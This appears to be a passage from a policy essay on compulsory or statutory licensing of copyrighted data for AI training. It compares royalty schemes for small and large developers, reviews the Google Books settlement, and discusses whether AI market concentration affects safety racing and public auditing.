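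A copyright owner may sue even a poor company that competes with it directly, because stopping the competitor is worth more than the damages. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, which closed because of the cost of the case. A public legal or medical search engine could face the same risk, although a general language model probably would not.

Jing warns that collecting societies could make small developers worth pursuing by spreading the cost of enforcement over thousands of standard claims. Some patent owners already do this by sending letters to small businesses and settling with each for a few thousand dollars. A collecting body under a statutory licence for AI would still need the right to sue, but exempting developers with little revenue would stop it from suing those least able to defend themselves.

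### Two developers and three ways to pay

Suppose two developers want the same newspaper archive, one with revenue of $20 billion a year and the other with $20 million. Under a private contract, the publisher charges each $10 million a year. Under a statutory licence, each pays 2% of its revenue for the archive and everything else the licence covers. A third scheme charges 2% only on revenue above $50 million.

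The table shows what each developer would have left after payment. Before any payment, the large developer has 1,000 times the revenue of the small one. The last column adds $250,000 a year for safety testing, the same amount assumed earlier for a public builder.

| Scheme | Small developer pays | Large developer pays | Ratio of remaining revenue | Ratio after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $10 million | $10 million | 1,999 to 1 | 2,050 to 1 |
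| 2% royalty | $400,000 | $400 million | 1,000 to 1 | 1,013 to 1 |
| 2% above $50 million | $0 | $399 million | 980 to 1 | 992 to 1 |

The fixed price takes half of the small developer's revenue and 0.05% of the large one's, so it doubles the gap between them. A plain royalty leaves the gap unchanged, and the threshold narrows it by only 2%. Moving from private contracts to a royalty would therefore help the small developer a great deal, mainly by removing a disadvantage, but its competitor would still have nearly a thousand times as much money.

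Safety testing could cancel the benefit of the threshold. If testing cost each developer more than about $400,000 a year, the ratio would rise above 1,000 to 1 again, and the whole scheme would leave the small developer worse off relative to the large one than if both got the data for free. Free public testing would help the small developer more than a slightly lower royalty.

The example exaggerates the problem with fixed prices in one respect. Publishers do not charge everyone the same, and OpenAI reportedly pays Indian newspaper groups a tenth or less of what it pays News Corp. A publisher might offer the small developer the archive for $200,000 rather than earn nothing. But a developer needs many archives, and ten at $10 million each would cost five times the small developer's revenue.

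A royalty on revenue also takes a larger share of profit from developers with lower margins. If the small developer keeps 4% of its revenue as profit, a 2% royalty that it can't pass on to customers takes half of that profit. The same royalty would take about 7% of the profit of a large developer with a 30% margin. This is a good reason for a threshold, even if its effect on the ratio looks trivial.

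### How a licence could help newcomers

Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, argues that private licensing concentrates both AI development and publishing. Only large developers can afford the specialists who negotiate, audit and integrate big contracts, and only large publishers are worth negotiating with. Even a contract that is not formally exclusive can favour the leading developer through volume discounts or early access. A statutory licence would give every qualified developer the same works on published terms, and the largest developers would pay most of the total.

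A statutory licence could stop exclusive deals from shutting out new developers, which was much the same aim as that of the 1909 licence for piano rolls. It would help most where owners refuse to deal with anyone new or withdraw from existing deals. EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal* reported that Reddit has considered ending Google's access for training. Google could probably manage without that data, but a young company whose product depended on one such source might not. However, Reddit's users generally own the copyright in their posts. Reddit sells a reliable feed of those posts, and a copyright licence would not oblige it to keep supplying one.

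García proposes a narrower compulsory licence, which would apply only after an owner had licensed a single developer exclusively for, say, six months. The official rate would be deliberately unattractive, so that owners would prefer to negotiate with several developers. Publishers would like the proposal because it would leave most private bargaining alone. But an owner could avoid the licence by selling to two large developers at $50 million a year each, much as News Corp has done, and a university still could not afford the archive. Since few deals now appear to be exclusive, the licence would rarely apply.

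The Brookings commentary supports a statutory licence that publishers could opt out of to make their own deals. This would bring in local newspapers that no developer has approached. But the owners of the most valuable archives would probably opt out, because a company already earning $50 million a year from one developer would hardly accept a small share of a common pool. Small developers would then have the same access as their largest competitors, except to the material those competitors had licensed privately.

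India's plan allows no such exit. Takshashila's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* opposes the plan but predicts that it would help Indian model developers, because they would gain access to training data while larger companies bore most of the cost. It describes a greater risk to Indian firms that build products on foreign models, which would have fewer models to choose from if some developers withdrew. Stephens (2026), in *India’s Proposed Compulsory Licensing Scheme for AI Training*, says that existing private licences would have to end and that new ones would be illegal. Such a ban would remove exclusive deals, but Stephens's claim is hard to reconcile with the committee's proposed discount for data that a developer has under contract.

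### What the leaders would keep

Frontier developers could take the same licence, and a 2% royalty would not stop them. Some economists doubt that copyrighted data is much of an obstacle to frontier developers' competitors. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (Abbott and Marar, 2026) argues that open datasets and commercial data markets already give newcomers what they need. The argument is fairly convincing for general English text, given how well the Common Pile models performed, but much less so for Dutch newspapers or paywalled biomedical research.

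The market is also moving towards material that a training licence would not cover. Media and the Machine counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023 and 18 in 2025, and projected 34 for 2026. Under these deals, a model fetches current articles to answer questions instead of training on old ones. Burns, Watson and colleagues (2024) judged in *AI, press and licensing* that current news is far more valuable to developers than archives, partly because any one publisher adds very little to a large training set. A statutory licence could therefore let a public developer train on every newspaper in the country without giving it the right to fetch current news for its users.

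Large developers have other data of their own. Hundreds of millions of people correct, rephrase and rate answers from these developers' chatbots, and those records show what users want from a model, which books do not. Developers also commission new material. Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write examples for AI developers, had annual revenue of about $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is nine times what News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI each year. The examples are unpublished, so a licence limited to lawfully accessible works would not cover them.

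Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, also favours leading developers because producing good examples in bulk takes a strong model and a lot of computing power. Smaller developers could buy such text from a leading company's service, but the terms generally forbid customers from using it to build a competing model.

Computing power is a much larger advantage than any of these. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Another estimate, for five technology companies, is up to $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). At the lower figure, the four companies spend about $82 million an hour. The entire budget of the five-year, $152 million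 American project led by the Allen Institute would pay for less than two hours of that spending.

The comparison is a little unfair, since much of the money is spent on serving customers and renting computers to other businesses. Still, no plausible discount on data would close a gap of this size. Public Knowledge expects the scarcity of skilled researchers and the cost of supercomputers to favour the largest existing companies, even if governments adopt policies to promote competition.

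A royalty could help more if part of it paid for public computing, as Open Future proposes for its levy. In the example above, the large developer would pay about $400 million a year, and a tenth of each year's payment would nearly match OpenEuroLLM's entire budget. That tenth could pay for several good models in languages that frontier developers serve badly, though not for a frontier model.

### Reserving the licence for public builders

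If equal licence terms do not change the leading developers' position, a legislature could set different terms for different developers. It could limit the licence to public developers, as section 118 does for public broadcasters, or charge large developers more. Under either rule, the companies that narrowly fail to qualify for the better terms would gain the most from qualifying.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 and has since become one of the largest AI companies in the world. A licence for non-profits would have covered its early models, and everything it learned from them would have passed to the business. A statute could deal with this by requiring yearly checks of a developer's status and charging the full royalty from the day a company takes over a model or uses it for profit, but charging for what the staff had learned would be much harder.

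Size thresholds also give companies a reason to restructure. A group with $20 billion in revenue could avoid a $50 million threshold by splitting into 400 subsidiaries, unless the law counted the group's total revenue. Large companies can also benefit from a small developer's exemption without owning the developer. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and paid to license its models, which gave it much of the company's value without an acquisition. The royalty should therefore depend on who earns money from a model as well as who trained it.

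The fee also needs to apply only to revenue above the $50 million threshold, as with a tax allowance. If a developer with $50 million in revenue owed nothing and one with $51 million owed 2% of all its revenue, the extra $1 million in sales would trigger a fee of $1.02 million. Developers near the threshold would then have a reason to stop growing or to delay invoices until the next year.

Political capture is harder to prevent through careful drafting. Governments like to have a national AI company and may define "public" or "small" developers in ways that suit it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act. Mistral lobbied for the change, presenting itself as a European alternative to the large American developers. Less than three months after negotiators agreed on the text, it announced a partnership with Microsoft. A ministry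 that could choose the licensees might also favour universities that supported its policies.

A public register, fixed criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, as would keeping the special terms modest. A free licence for a university that gives its model away costs copyright owners little and attracts few impostors, but companies would have a reason to lobby for the right to sell AI services without paying the royalty that their competitors owe.

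### The Google Books settlement

American courts have considered what happens when one company gets a licence to works that nobody else can use. Google began scanning library books in 2004, and authors and publishers sued it the following year. In 2008 the parties proposed a settlement under which Google would pay $125 million and could scan books and sell access to out-of-print ones unless the copyright owners objected. The owners would receive 63% of the revenue through a new registry.

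The arrangement looked like a statutory licence with an opt-out, except that a class action created it instead of a legislature. A class action can bind owners who never appear in court, including those nobody can find. This one could therefore let Google use unclaimed books, but it could not give competitors the same permission because they were not parties to the case. A competitor would have had to scan millions of books without permission, wait to be sued, and hope to settle on the same terms.

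Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011, partly because it would give Google a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works and partly because Congress, not private parties, should decide what happens to such works. The parties had tried to meet the first objection in an amended version, which let an independent trustee license unclaimed books to other companies as far as the law allowed, but no law allowed it. A statutory licence open to every developer would have supplied the missing permission.

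Lemley and Noti-Victor treat the decision as a model for AI cases, in which judges should ask how a settlement affects companies that are not part of it. A class settlement that let OpenAI train on unclaimed books for years would raise the same problem as Google's settlement. The *Bartz* settlement avoided that problem by releasing only claims about Anthropic's past conduct.

The later history of Google's book scanning suggests that equal permission may not produce equal competitors. Judge Chin ruled in 2013 that Google's scanning and search tool were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Any company could now do the same in principle, but Google already had the scans and few others could afford to make them.

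The main exceptions were the libraries that had lent Google the books. They had bargained for copies of the scans, and many pooled them in HathiTrust, a non-profit digital library. In 2025 Harvard released nearly a million of its scanned out-of-copyright books as training data, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI. Public institutions benefited because they had insisted on copies when a company needed their collections. A national library that lets a frontier developer digitise its newspapers should also ask for copies, and for the right to share them with other licensed builders.

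### Would less concentration make AI safer?

Some safety researchers fear that more competitors would make developers less careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each decides how much care to take. More care makes a disaster less likely but slows the team down.

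In one version, every team knows how capable the others are. Suppose that capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and that each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The leading team can then take only as much care as its lead allows, because if it took more, the runner-up would cut corners and overtake it. With n teams, the average lead is:

average lead = 1 / (n + 1)

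The winner's average level of care is 0.33 when two teams compete and 0.17 when five do, on a scale where 1 means complete care. This result depends on strong assumptions, above all that the winner takes everything and that nobody enforces safety rules. But developers do watch each other, and OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

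Under the formula, how much care developers take depends on the gap between the leader and the runner-up, so public builders would add little to this pressure. A Dutch university whose model is years behind does not affect that gap, but a licence that helped a rich start-up catch up with the leaders could narrow it. Anyone worried about racing therefore has a reason to prefer special terms for public builders to a general subsidy for entry.

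A small number of frontier developers also has practical advantages for a regulator. The White House was able to bring together executives of six companies to sign its safety accord, which would have been far harder with sixty. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue, by contrast, that an unregulated AI oligopoly harms national security, society, politics and the economy. If hospitals and ministries depend on two or three suppliers, a government will hesitate to take an unsafe model off the market. A public model that could do part of the work, even if less well, would make a withdrawal easier to carry out.

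Public builders can also let more people examine how models behave. More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only query a model may miss faults that someone with its weights, training data and documentation could find. Companies can give selected auditors this access, but a public builder can give it to every researcher.

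It is uncertain how much research on a small public model applies to a much larger private one. For example, researchers can learn little about how to stop a model from planning cyberattacks by studying one that can't plan them. Methods probably transfer better than findings. The KTH team needed the Allen Institute's open data and training recipe to measure how often tests for unlicensed training go wrong, and regulators can use those error rates to decide what evidence to demand from companies that publish neither. A public model used for this purpose needs enough data and computing power to behave like the systems people use, but it does not have to compete with the frontier developers.
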